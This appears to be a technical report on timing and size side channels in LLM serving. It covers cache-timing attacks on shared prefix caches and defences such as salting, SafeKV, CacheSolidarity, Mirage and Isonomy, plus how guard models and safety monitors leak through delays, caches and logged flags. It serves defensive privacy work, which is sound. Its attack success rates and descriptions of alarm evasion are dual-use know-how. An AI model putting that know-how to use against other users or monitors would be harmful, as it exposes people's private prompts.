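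After Weiss and colleagues reported their method for reconstructing text, Cloudflare reproduced their examples but found that accuracy "varied immensely" with other prompts and models. It then added padding to replies from the models it hosts and to those passing through AI Gateway, its relay to other providers. A developer can therefore get padding from Cloudflare even if the model's provider offers none. If replies pass through the developer's server, the padding still ends there.

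The other four changes came after McDonald and Bar Or began sending warnings in June 2025. The researchers delayed publication until November to give companies time to respond. Some providers declined to make changes, and several never answered repeated messages. The paper doesn't name these providers, so customers of the other seven hosts in the experiment can't tell from it how their provider responded.

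The published before-and-after figures cover only Azure, not Mistral or xAI. Microsoft says it has verified that Azure's padding reduced the risk to a level it no longer considers practical. Microsoft advises worried users to choose providers with defences, turn off streaming, use a virtual private network (VPN), or avoid very sensitive topics on networks they don't trust. A VPN hides the traffic's destination from the local network, but it usually does little to disguise packet sizes and timing, and the VPN company can still see where the traffic goes.

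OpenAI's padding is on by default, but developers can turn it off. *Class ResponseCreateParams.StreamOptions*, a reference page for OpenAI's Java library, describes the overhead as small and suggests turning padding off to save bandwidth if the developer trusts the network links to OpenAI. *Create chat completion*, the current reference for another OpenAI interface, still lists the setting. The developer's choice applies to everyone who uses the application, but padding affects only the connection between the application and OpenAI. If the developer's server passes replies on to users, that connection needs a separate defence, which the developer has to add.

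## Which defences protect shared caches, and what do they cost?

Full isolation gives each customer a separate cache. A request can then match only text that the same customer sent before, so a fast reply reveals nothing about anyone else. This is the simplest defence against customers who test a shared cache by timing their own replies, which padding and token grouping don't prevent. Without a shared cache, Ben's reply in the museum-guide example would start after 191 milliseconds instead of 102.

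Customers still benefit from caching within their own conversations, but the service can't reuse cached work between customers, so it has to process the same instructions or document again for each one.

### Salting the cache in vLLM

An operator can isolate customers without running separate caches. vLLM's *Automatic Prefix Caching* explains that the engine identifies each block of text by a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the block's tokens and the previous block's hash. A request can include an extra value called a salt, which vLLM mixes into the first block's hash and which therefore changes every later hash too. Two customers who send identical text with different salts cannot match each other's blocks. Customers who trust each other can use the same salt so that they still share cached blocks.

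NVD's *CVE-2025-46570 Detail* (2025), an entry in the US government's database of software flaws, lists vLLM's timing leak as fixed in version 0.9.0. But salts are optional, so upgrading gives no protection unless someone also sets them. On W&B Inference, a hosted service, the customer decides whether to set one. Addagada's *Governing the KV Cache* (2026) proposes that the server compute each salt from the customer's identity and a secret key, so that customers can't work out each other's salts. Computing a salt this way takes about 1.3 microseconds.

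vLLM describes salting as protection "without compromising performance". That is true of the hashing itself, but customers with different salts still lose the reuse between them. Salting also doesn't work for semantic caches, which match questions by meaning. There, the operator has to keep a separate store of questions for each customer.

### What isolation costs

The prefill work for an average request is

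tokens to process = prompt length − hit rate × length of shared prefix

Suppose every prompt has 2,500 tokens, and the first 2,000 are instructions that an application sends for all its customers. With a shared cache, the instructions are already stored for 90% of requests. With a separate cache for each customer, this falls to 40%, because many customers haven't used the application recently.

- Shared cache: 2,500 − 0.9 × 2,000 = 700 tokens
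- Separate caches: 2,500 − 0.4 × 2,000 = 1,700 tokens

Isolation adds 1,000 tokens of prefill per request. Addagada ran a model with 7 billion parameters on an A100 GPU and measured a first-token time of 149.6 milliseconds when a 2,119-token prefix was uncached and 32.8 milliseconds when it was cached. Caching saved about 0.055 milliseconds per token, so 1,000 extra tokens would take about 55 milliseconds. At ten requests per second, isolation would use more than half of one GPU's time.

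How much this reduces the number of requests a server can handle depends on the rest of the work. Yan and Zhang (2026), in *Mirage*, give the ratio as

capacity with sharing / capacity with isolation = 1 + extra prefill / usual work per request

If a request normally takes 92 milliseconds of GPU time, the ratio is 1 + 55/92, or about 1.6. If long replies raise that time to 550 milliseconds, the ratio falls to 1.1. Isolation therefore increases GPU time by the largest proportion when prompts share a long opening and replies are short.

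The measured performance loss from isolating users varies widely. In *Selective KV-Cache Sharing to Mitigate Timing Side-Channels in LLM Inference*, Chu, Shen and colleagues (2025) found that rates of reuse between users were 9%, 25% and 63% in three collections of prompts. In their tests, isolating users increased the time to first token by 2% to 9% for a Llama 2 model with 13 billion parameters and by 8% to 39% for one with 70 billion. In *Isonomy*, Sun and Xiao (2026) found that isolating accounts kept 94.5% of the throughput achieved with unrestricted sharing.

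An operator can avoid much of the slowdown by sharing only the common instructions. Addagada suggests adding the salt where customers' prompts begin to differ, instead of at the start. With 2,000 shared tokens and 119 private ones, this would preserve an estimated 93% of the time saved by caching. The figure is an extrapolation from the timings above, and vLLM's salt can't yet be placed partway through a prompt. NVIDIA similarly recommends putting a hard-to-guess session identifier directly after the system prompt, which needs no change to the engine. Everything after the identifier is then cached separately for each session.

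Both methods leave the instructions in the shared part of the cache. Addagada argues that this doesn't reduce privacy because the instructions are the same for everyone, but also warns that they often contain proprietary policies that a competitor might want to recover.

### SafeKV: share what looks harmless

Chu and colleagues designed SafeKV to isolate only private text. They assume an observer who can open any number of accounts, coordinate them and time the replies, but has no access to the server. SafeKV works as follows:

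1. It marks each new block as private, so that only the customer who created it can reuse it.
2. Fixed rules look for obvious identifiers, such as email addresses and phone numbers. This takes about 0.1 milliseconds.
3. A small language model checks for private information that the rules missed, which takes 113 to 125 milliseconds on average.
4. If the small model is unsure, the main model checks the block together with the recent conversation. Fewer than 8% of requests get this far.
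5. If the block passes, SafeKV makes it available to everyone. It keeps watching how customers use the block and makes it private again if the pattern looks suspicious.

The checks run in the background, so they delay sharing but not the reply.

Chu and colleagues report an average defence success rate above 94%, meaning the share of observation periods in which the observer could not reliably tell cache hits from misses on sensitive text. It does not measure the share of secrets that stayed safe. The small model was about 97% accurate on ordinary test prompts but only roughly 50% accurate on longer prompts where privacy depended on context. A large model such as DeepSeek-R1 was more than 90% accurate on those longer prompts, but it checks only the cases the small model is unsure about. If the small model confidently labels sensitive text as safe, nothing corrects the error before the text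 becomes shareable.

SafeKV's advantage over full isolation was largest in long conversations. With DeepSeek-R1, full isolation increased the time to first token by 118% compared with unrestricted sharing, while SafeKV increased it by 34%. With a 235-billion-parameter Qwen model, the increases were 50% and 12%. At 16 requests per second, SafeKV's throughput was 1.36 to 2.66 times that of isolation. But when customers had only a long system prompt in common, SafeKV was slightly slower than a policy of sharing only the system prompt.

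An operator also needs spare hardware for the checks. Pennas, Papaioannou and colleagues (2026) built their own version of SafeKV for *CacheSolidarity* because the original code was not public. When the small model that runs the checks shared a GPU with a 13-billion-parameter Llama model, it left less memory for the cache, and SafeKV reused less text than full isolation did. With a separate GPU for the checks and a 70-billion-parameter model, SafeKV clearly outperformed isolation.

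### CacheSolidarity: isolate what several people use

CacheSolidarity relies only on who has used the text, not on what the text means. Pennas and colleagues assume the observer is an ordinary user who can see which parts of their own requests hit the cache.

Suppose Ana sends a standard letter template followed by a client's name. CacheSolidarity records her as the owner of the stored blocks. When Ben sends the same template with a different name, the system detects the reuse and flags the last block the two prompts share. Cara can still reuse the template up to the flagged block, but not Ana's or Ben's continuation, even if she sends the same name. The server processes her continuation from scratch, so the name takes just as long to process whether or not someone else has sent it.

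CacheSolidarity can also switch off its protection when hits and misses take about the same time, as they often do on a busy server. It estimates how much the two sets of times overlap. The operator chooses the overlap above which protection stops, and a threshold of 100% keeps protection always on. Pennas and colleagues recommend 80% to 100% for medical and legal applications.

CacheSolidarity proves that an observer learns nothing about other people's stored text unless the secret is in the first block of the prompt, where there is no earlier block to flag, or the observer guesses the text correctly before anyone else has reused it. To find out how often these exceptions occur, the researchers searched four collections of real prompts for personal information and had a language model guess it. CacheSolidarity protected 96.12% of prompts on average, compared with 96.95% for the researchers'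 version of SafeKV. Correct first guesses account for most of the 3.88% that CacheSolidarity left unprotected, and secrets in the first block account for the rest. An observer who knew something about the person would presumably guess better than the model did.

Compared with full isolation, CacheSolidarity reused up to 70% more cached text and reduced latency by up to 30%. On average, its performance was within 5% to 10% of unrestricted sharing. Some of that gap comes from harmless text that CacheSolidarity isolated because several people had used it. The main workloads were small, with ten users sending 100 requests each, and the researchers measured delay and reuse rather than throughput.

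### Mirage: use the cache but delay the reply

Mirage lets every request use the shared cache and hides the time saved. Yan and Zhang assume an observer who has one or more accounts, can time every token of a reply, and can force text out of the cache.

The operator decides which prompt openings are sensitive. For each of these, Mirage counts how many different continuations a user has tried, and the count falls over time. By default, Mirage replies normally to the first continuation. If a second one follows soon afterwards, it starts delaying that user's replies for that opening.

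Mirage delays both cache hits and misses until nearly all misses of the same length would have finished, based on the 97th percentile of recent misses plus a safety margin. In one test with Llama-3-8B, it increased the time to first token for a hit from about 150 milliseconds to 418. It then delayed all later tokens by the same amount, because the tokens generated during the wait would otherwise arrive in a burst and reveal the hit. The GPU can process other requests while the finished text waits.

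Yan and Zhang compared several defences, using three published attacks on three models. The table gives the highest success rate on any model for two of the attacks. It also gives the median time to first token for Llama-3-8B when 64 customers' prompts shared one sensitive opening.

| Defence | Recovering one token | Recovering a name and condition | Delay at 8 requests per second | Delay at 16 requests per second |
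|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.4% | 59.4% | 86 ms | 542 ms |
| Full isolation | 1.0% | 0.0% | 88 ms | 1,858 ms |
| SafeKV | 2.0% | 0.0% | 88 ms | 1,777 ms |
| Mirage | 0.2% | 0.4% | 91 ms | 611 ms |

All three defences reduced the attacks to roughly the level of guessing. At the lower load, they had almost no effect on performance. At the higher load, isolation and SafeKV had to process the same opening repeatedly, and requests began to queue. The opening was sensitive and SafeKV doesn't share sensitive text, so it performed almost as badly as isolation.

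### What Mirage guarantees

Mirage's formal guarantee concerns the observer's advantage, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for certainty. Let δ be the largest advantage that anyone could get from the first token's delay. Yan and Zhang prove that, for a single request, timing the whole reply can't give an advantage greater than δ, if two conditions hold:

- Mirage has recognised the opening as sensitive and is already delaying replies.
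- Once the observer knows the first delay, the gaps between later tokens reveal nothing more about the cache.

The proof does not show that δ is small. Yan and Zhang derive an upper limit,

δ ≤ (1 − 0.97) + error in the estimated miss times + share of hits slower than the target

but the last two terms depend on the server's load, so they also measured the leak. A classifier with 20 measurements of each guess achieved an AUROC of 0.53, compared with 0.96 when Mirage was off. They convert this to a δ of about 0.06.

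They acknowledge that a test like this gives only a lower bound on δ, since a better classifier might find more leakage. Their own classifiers did somewhat better on other models, with AUROCs of up to 0.58 on Llama-3-8B and 0.63 on a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. The same conversion would give a δ of 0.26 for the DeepSeek result. Part of that could be noise, because they counted deviations from 0.5 in either direction as leakage, but 0.06 is still not a safe upper limit for every model.

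### When is Mirage 1.6 times faster?

Mirage showed its throughput advantage in a test with Llama-3-8B on A40 GPUs, with up to 16 requests running at once. With full isolation, the server could handle at most about 14 requests per second. When 24 requests arrived per second, the server completed about 1.6 times as many with Mirage as with isolation, and nearly as many as with no defence. The capacity formula above implies that isolation added about 60% to the work per request.

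Below about 14 requests per second, isolation also kept up with demand, so Mirage had no throughput advantage. The 1.6-fold advantage matters to an operator whose GPUs are nearly full, and it would be smaller if prompts shared shorter openings or replies were longer. Mirage delayed only 5% of the requests in this test. Delaying more would not use more GPU time, but more customers would have to wait.

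### How each design can fail

SafeKV fails if it classifies private text as shareable. In tests by Pennas and colleagues, it missed indirect clues such as "I pick up insulin weekly". Chu and colleagues reply that SafeKV can stop sharing a block it has already shared. In their test, the observer could no longer tell hits from misses after this, but the text was exposed until then. Mirage also depends on labels, because it doesn't watch prompt openings that the operator considers public. Yan and Zhang suggest treating everything in a private application as sensitive unless the operator has approved it. CacheSolidarity doesn't classify text, so it avoids this problem.

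A patient observer might stay below the threshold that triggers a defence. This is mainly a concern for Mirage, whose count fades over time, unlike CacheSolidarity's flags. Yan and Zhang argue that the text would normally leave the cache before such an observer learned much. When they assumed that the text stayed in the cache and made other assumptions in the observer's favour, the success rate was 76.5%. They consider this combination unrealistic, but their argument is weaker for services that keep cached text for hours. For SafeKV, Chu and colleagues say that operators must tune the alarm to their traffic, since a more sensitive alarm also prevents harmless reuse.

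Several accounts working together might avoid an alarm that watches each account separately. CacheSolidarity's proof holds for any number of accounts because the flag is attached to the text, not to a user. Chu and colleagues include cooperating accounts in their threat model, but they describe SafeKV's alarm inconsistently. In one section, it is triggered by a rise in the number of distinct users relative to hits, and in another, by a fall. They don't report separate results for cooperating accounts.

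Mirage keeps one count for each signed-in user and a single count for all anonymous traffic. The shared count handles anonymous users who keep changing identity, but not someone who has several signed-in accounts. One count for everybody would handle both, but in a stress test it led Mirage to delay 93% of legitimate requests, from 25 to 87 milliseconds. Separate counts reduced that share to zero, though only in a simulation.

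CacheSolidarity and the default setting of Mirage also share a weakness, because the response time can still reveal whether an observer's first guess is in the cache. One guess may be enough to confirm an existing suspicion, although Yan and Zhang argue that it is unlikely to reveal an unpredictable secret. Mirage can delay the first reply as well, but this slows legitimate first visits from 150 to 417 milliseconds on Llama-3-8B. Pennas and colleagues recommend full isolation for anyone who needs absolute security.

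### Hiding every hit, including the first

Sun and Xiao criticise designs that let an attacker's first guess through. Their system, Isonomy, isolates every request by default, even from other requests in the same account. This matters when a reseller's customers share an account, or when a compromised AI agent can send requests from its owner's account.

Like Mirage, Isonomy uses the shared cache and delays the reply, but it doesn't wait for suspicious behaviour. Whenever a request hits cached text from outside its sharing group, Isonomy holds the reply until it would have been ready without the hit. That moment is hard to determine because the server never does the work that the hit saved. Isonomy either predicts it from the current queue and adds randomness, or reserves the time that the work would have taken and lets other requests use that time. It also reports and bills the hit as a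 miss.

On eight servers, an observer's estimated advantage was at most 0.07 with Isonomy, compared with up to 0.98 without protection. When Isonomy predicted the release times, it kept 98.4% of unprotected throughput, compared with 94.5% for isolation by account, because it still reuses text across accounts. It added at most a quarter of a second to the 90th-percentile time to first token.

Isonomy delays only the request that hits the cache, so it relies on other customers being unable to notice the work that the hit saved. Sun and Xiao tested this on services from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google by sending either a very long prompt or a short one, then immediately sending another request. The second request's timing did not reveal whether the first prompt was long or short (advantage at most 0.037, at 95% confidence). Laboratory servers have leaked in this way, so an operator of a small service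 would need to run the same test before relying on Isonomy.

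## How should a deployer that monitors for safety choose its defences?

A safety monitor can make a service's traffic more or less private, depending on how the deployer sets it up. If the monitor checks replies in chunks, a network observer may no longer see the length of each token. But if some requests go through a slower check, the extra delay can reveal which ones.

### How long guard models take

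Khatri and colleagues took their range of 4 to 1,430 milliseconds per turn from *DeepContext* (Albrethsen, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), which introduces a guard model of the same name. The upper figure is doubtful. The paper's discussion gives 1,430 milliseconds for a guard called Granite Guardian, but its table of results gives 125, and no guard in that table took longer than 317:

| Guard | Average delay per turn |
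|---|---|
| Two small classifiers | 4 ms |
| DeepContext | 19 ms |
| Three guard models with 8 to 12 billion parameters | 43–125 ms |
| Cloud services from Microsoft, Google and Amazon | 77–235 ms |
| GPT-5 nano, with instructions to act as a judge | 317 ms |

The researchers ran the local guards on an A100 GPU, while the figures for the cloud services and GPT-5 nano include network delay. Cloud services also receive every prompt they check, and Ahmed, Borsha and colleagues call this a significant privacy concern in *Reflex-Guard* (2026). Their guard runs locally and takes 37.6 milliseconds, compared with 255 for the older Llama Guard 2. Reasoning models used as judges are far slower, taking up to 8.6 seconds in *No Free Lunch with Guardrails* (2025).

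A slower guard isn't always more accurate. When Albrethsen and colleagues tested guards on multi-turn conversations, Granite Guardian and one of the 4-millisecond classifiers had the same F1 score, 0.67. The larger guards did better on single prompts.

A guard's delay can also vary widely around its average. *Persona Guardrail* (2026) describes a guard in commercial use with a median delay of 19 to 25 milliseconds, but the slowest tenth of its checks took more than about 57. In *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026), the monitor's delay on one CPU grew with the length of the conversation, from 73 milliseconds per turn in conversations of 8 turns to 407 at 32 turns and 1,743 at 128. A network observer learns little from this growth, since they can count the turns anyway, but it makes a constant delay hard to maintain. DeepContext avoids the problem by carrying a fixed-size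 summary from one turn to the next instead of rereading the conversation.

### How much computing power monitoring needs

Anthropic's first classifiers, which *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes, added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. Their successor uses a cheap probe on every exchange and sends only suspicious ones to a larger classifier. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, give its overhead as 3.5%, but this is relative to the earlier classifiers, not to the model they protect. Multiplying the two figures gives

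0.035 × 23.7% ≈ 0.8%

which fits the figure of roughly 1% in Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*.

Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind report similar savings in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026). They note that checking every request with a model as capable as the one answering it could double the cost of a service. They combined a probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The combination made fewer errors than Flash alone, at about one-fiftieth of the cost.

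Monitoring can still take a lot of computing power when the checks involve reasoning. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) says that safety reasoning took up to 16% of total computing power in some launches. The company uses small classifiers to decide what gets this more intensive review.

All three companies therefore run compute-intensive checks on only part of their traffic, which can make the delay depend on content. What a delay indicates depends on the system's design. In the system that Kramár and colleagues tested, the probe alone classifies clearly harmless and clearly harmful requests, and only uncertain cases go to Flash. A slow check there would indicate that the probe's result was uncertain, not that the request was probably harmful.

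Anthropic's system sends every request that the probe flags as suspicious to the second check. Cunningham and colleagues ran the system for a month on real traffic without letting it block anything. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic, and the whole system would have refused 0.05%, or about one in 110 of the escalated exchanges. An observer who took an escalation for a refusal would therefore nearly always be wrong, but might still learn something about the topic, because the classifiers look for content about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

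A probe is a good starting point for a deployer that runs its own model because it adds almost no delay. But probes can be unreliable on kinds of text missing from their training data, which is one reason to pair them with a larger classifier. Customers of a closed model usually can't read its activations, so they have to use a separate guard or rely on the provider's.

### Checking replies in chunks

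A service that checks each chunk before delivery and sends it as one message gets token grouping at no extra cost.

Suppose a model writes a 600-token reply at 20 milliseconds per token and four characters per token. With a check every 50 characters, the default for agents on Amazon Bedrock, the reply needs 48 checks, and each chunk takes a quarter of a second to fill. With a check every 400 characters, the reply needs only six checks, but the user waits two seconds for each chunk. Larger chunks cost less to check and hide more from a network observer, but make the service feel slower.

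Chunks can still differ in size. Bedrock's interval is a minimum. In AWS's example with an interval of three, the chunks have between two and four characters. A deployer can hide these differences by padding every chunk to the same length, but the number of chunks would still show roughly how long the reply was.

Checking text after delivery adds no delay, so it creates no timing signal unless the monitor steps in. But the user may read harmful text before the monitor acts, which is why Microsoft required customers to apply for approval when it introduced this option in 2023. OpenAI sometimes runs its slower review this way to keep replies fast while still being able to intervene. If the review happens much later, the deployer has to store the conversation, and anyone who gains access to the stored copy can read it without a side channel.

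### Giving every request the same delay

Suppose a monitor clears 80% of requests in 30 milliseconds, and the other 20% need 400. The average is

0.8 × 30 + 0.2 × 400 = 104 milliseconds

An observer who can measure the 370-millisecond difference learns which requests needed the longer check. The deployer can prevent this by holding every result until 400 milliseconds have passed. This adds an average of 296 milliseconds per request, but only the 80% of requests that cleared quickly are delayed.

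The deployer can reduce this cost by starting the model and the monitor at the same time and holding back the reply until the check is done. If the model needs 350 milliseconds to produce its first token, the time to first token is:

| Arrangement | Quick check | Long check | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor first, then model | 380 ms | 750 ms | 454 ms |
| Monitor first, all results held until 400 ms | 750 ms | 750 ms | 750 ms |
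| Monitor and model together | 350 ms | 400 ms | 360 ms |
| Monitor and model together, all replies held until 400 ms | 400 ms | 400 ms | 400 ms |

Hiding the path now adds 40 milliseconds of delay instead of 296. Even if the deployer doesn't equalise the delays, the difference between the two paths shrinks from 370 milliseconds to 50. The model does some work on requests that the monitor then blocks, but this wastes little if blocks are as rare as in Anthropic's test.

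These figures are calculated rather than measured, and they assume that the longer check never takes more than 400 milliseconds. If it took longer, the extra delay would reveal that the longer check had been run. A deployer would therefore have to set the release time by its slowest checks, not their average.

Equal delay also doesn't hide a refusal, because a short reply still takes less time to generate than a long one. Hiding this difference would require something like constant-rate sending, which roughly quadrupled the traffic in the earlier example.

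Nobody appears to have published a test of whether a network observer can detect escalations on a real service. Running the monitor alongside the model is worthwhile even if escalations can't be detected, because it makes replies faster. Making 80% of requests wait an extra 370 milliseconds is harder to justify unless the deployer has measured a leak in its own traffic.

### The monitor's cache needs isolation too

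A deployer that gives each customer a separate cache for the main model can still leak information through the guard model that monitors prompts. The guard model reads the same prompts as the main model, often on a similar serving engine with its own prefix cache. If customers share that cache, the guard model may check a document faster when Ben sends it because Ana sent it earlier. Ben's reply then starts sooner, even though the main model processed the document from scratch.

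The timing difference could be large. A 7-billion-parameter guard would finish about 110 milliseconds sooner on a cached 2,000-token document, given the saving per token that Addagada measured on the same hardware. Nobody appears to have tested this leak on a guard model, but it follows from how prefix caches work. The leak disappears if the guard always finishes before the main model produces its first token, or if the service releases every result at a fixed time.

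Turning off the guard's cache as a defence would require a lot of extra computation. Cunningham and colleagues' classifier evaluates each new part of a reply together with the conversation so far, and they rely on caching to keep these repeated checks practical. *Persona Guardrail* also relies on caching to avoid reprocessing text that stays the same from one request to the next.

A deployer can isolate customers from one another and still reuse cached computation. A guard model's prompt usually begins with the safety policy, which can be the same for everyone, and continues with the customer's text. The deployer can share the cached policy and keep everything after it separate for each customer. Reusing the cache within a single conversation reveals nothing to other customers. If end users share one account, the deployer has to separate the cache by end user. Verdicts saved to avoid repeating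 checks need the same separation.

### Who can read the flags

Padding and separate caches don't protect information that the service logs. According to Microsoft's *Content filtering annotations*, its filters can return a category, such as self-harm, and a severity level for each request, even for categories and severity levels that the customer has chosen not to block. An application that logs these labels may therefore keep a record of which users discussed self-harm, including users who received a normal answer.

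A deployer should treat a safety flag as sensitive even if the log leaves out the conversation, because support staff, analysts or contractors may be able to read the log. It should also keep flags out of ordinary performance logs and delete them when it no longer needs them.

Routing records and bills need the same care because they can reveal a monitor's decision indirectly. Removing the individual records isn't enough, because in Chen's routing study each user's total revealed almost as much as the full log. A finance department usually needs only the total for a team or project, which reveals much less about any individual unless the team is very small.

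Reviewers need to see the flags to correct mistakes, and users need enough information about them to appeal. Albrethsen and colleagues suggest keeping DeepContext's internal state as an audit trail instead of storing and reading large text logs. This would reduce stored text but create a running record of how suspicious each user's conversations looked. A reviewer with only that record couldn't tell a novelist's question from a real threat.

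### What confidential computing protects

On an ordinary server, the provider can read every prompt. *OpenPcc* (2026) explains that if the provider rents the server from a cloud company, that company can inspect the machine's memory or analyse its traffic. Confidential computing uses hardware to deny access to both the provider and the cloud company. The model runs in a protected area, called an enclave, whose memory even the machine's operating system can't read.

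Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) describes how a user's device can send a prompt that only the enclave can read:

1. The enclave produces a signed document that identifies the code it is running and contains an encryption key.
2. The user's device checks the signature and confirms that the code is the expected version.
3. The device encrypts the prompt so that only the enclave can decrypt it.
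4. The enclave decrypts the prompt, runs the model and encrypts the reply.

Hazy Research's *Mind the Trust Gap* (2025) describes a working version that uses an AMD processor and an Nvidia H100 GPU. The user's device compares a fingerprint of the enclave's software with one the researchers published.

The GPU also needs protection, since the text passes through it. Some GPUs have a protected mode that encrypts data on the way in and out. Otherwise, the operator can connect an ordinary GPU to a protected processor, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that this "is not airtight" and may allow some side-channel attacks. They also say the GPU should disable its performance counters. This should block the measurements that Ding and colleagues used to estimate the load on each expert.

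Pattern Labs and Anthropic assume an attacker who controls the host machine and the network, and they list side channels among the remaining risks. Jo and colleagues demonstrated one such risk when they recovered text from a confidential virtual machine by observing its memory use, though only with an engine that runs on an ordinary processor and skips inactive neurons.

The design implies that other signals remain, although the report by Pattern Labs and Anthropic doesn't measure them. The cloud operator can no longer read the text, but like any network observer it can still see the sizes and arrival times of encrypted messages. The enclave has to pad its messages before encrypting them, because nothing outside the enclave can change their contents. If several customers share a cache inside the enclave, they can still time each other's cache hits. Encrypting memory also doesn't stop one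 program from slowing another that uses the same memory controller.

Confidential computing makes some kinds of monitoring harder. Users should be able to verify that their text is "not saved, copied or logged in a way that allows subsequent access". A monitor that reads the text has to run inside the enclave, since sending prompts to an outside moderation service would break that promise. The monitor can block a reply or send out a verdict, but a human reviewer can't read the conversation unless the text also leaves the enclave. If flagged conversations are an exception, the deployer has to tell users in advance.

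Enclaves also make it harder to keep safety rules secret. Users can trust an enclave only if someone can inspect its code, so Pattern Labs and Anthropic advise against putting the model owner's secrets in that code. A deployer that wants to keep its classifier private would presumably have to load it as encrypted data, like the model's weights.

### Which defence should come first?

The best defence to start with depends on who is most likely to be watching. In the table, "measured" means a published experiment supports the entry, though the experiment may have tested a different type of service. "Inferred" means the entry follows from how the system works.

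| Deployer | Main observer | First defence | Cost | Remaining leak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public chatbot | Network observer, such as an employer or internet provider | Check replies in chunks and pad each chunk to a fixed size, all the way to the user's device. Measured: grouping and padding each make topics harder to recognise. Inferred: the combination works better than either alone. | Inferred: about a quarter of a second to fill each 50-character chunk, plus the time for the check | Inferred: the length and duration of the reply, which can make a short refusal stand out |
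| Business API | Fellow customers, including strangers who share one account | Separate caches for each end user, for both the model and the monitor. Measured: isolation stops timing attacks on the model's cache. Inferred: the monitor needs it too. | Measured: 2% to 39% longer time to first token in one study, and 5.5% lower throughput in another | Measured: topics, from unpadded traffic between the customer's own server and its users. Inferred: flags and bills in the customer's records. |
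| Self-hosted model on shared hardware | Co-tenant, or the owner of the machine | Against a co-tenant, a separate memory controller or machine. Measured: separate controllers nearly eliminate the slowdown. Against the owner, confidential computing. | Inferred: less freedom to place jobs, and possibly idle hardware. No measured overhead for separate controllers. | Measured: text, if the owner watches an engine that skips inactive neurons. Inferred: message sizes and timing. |
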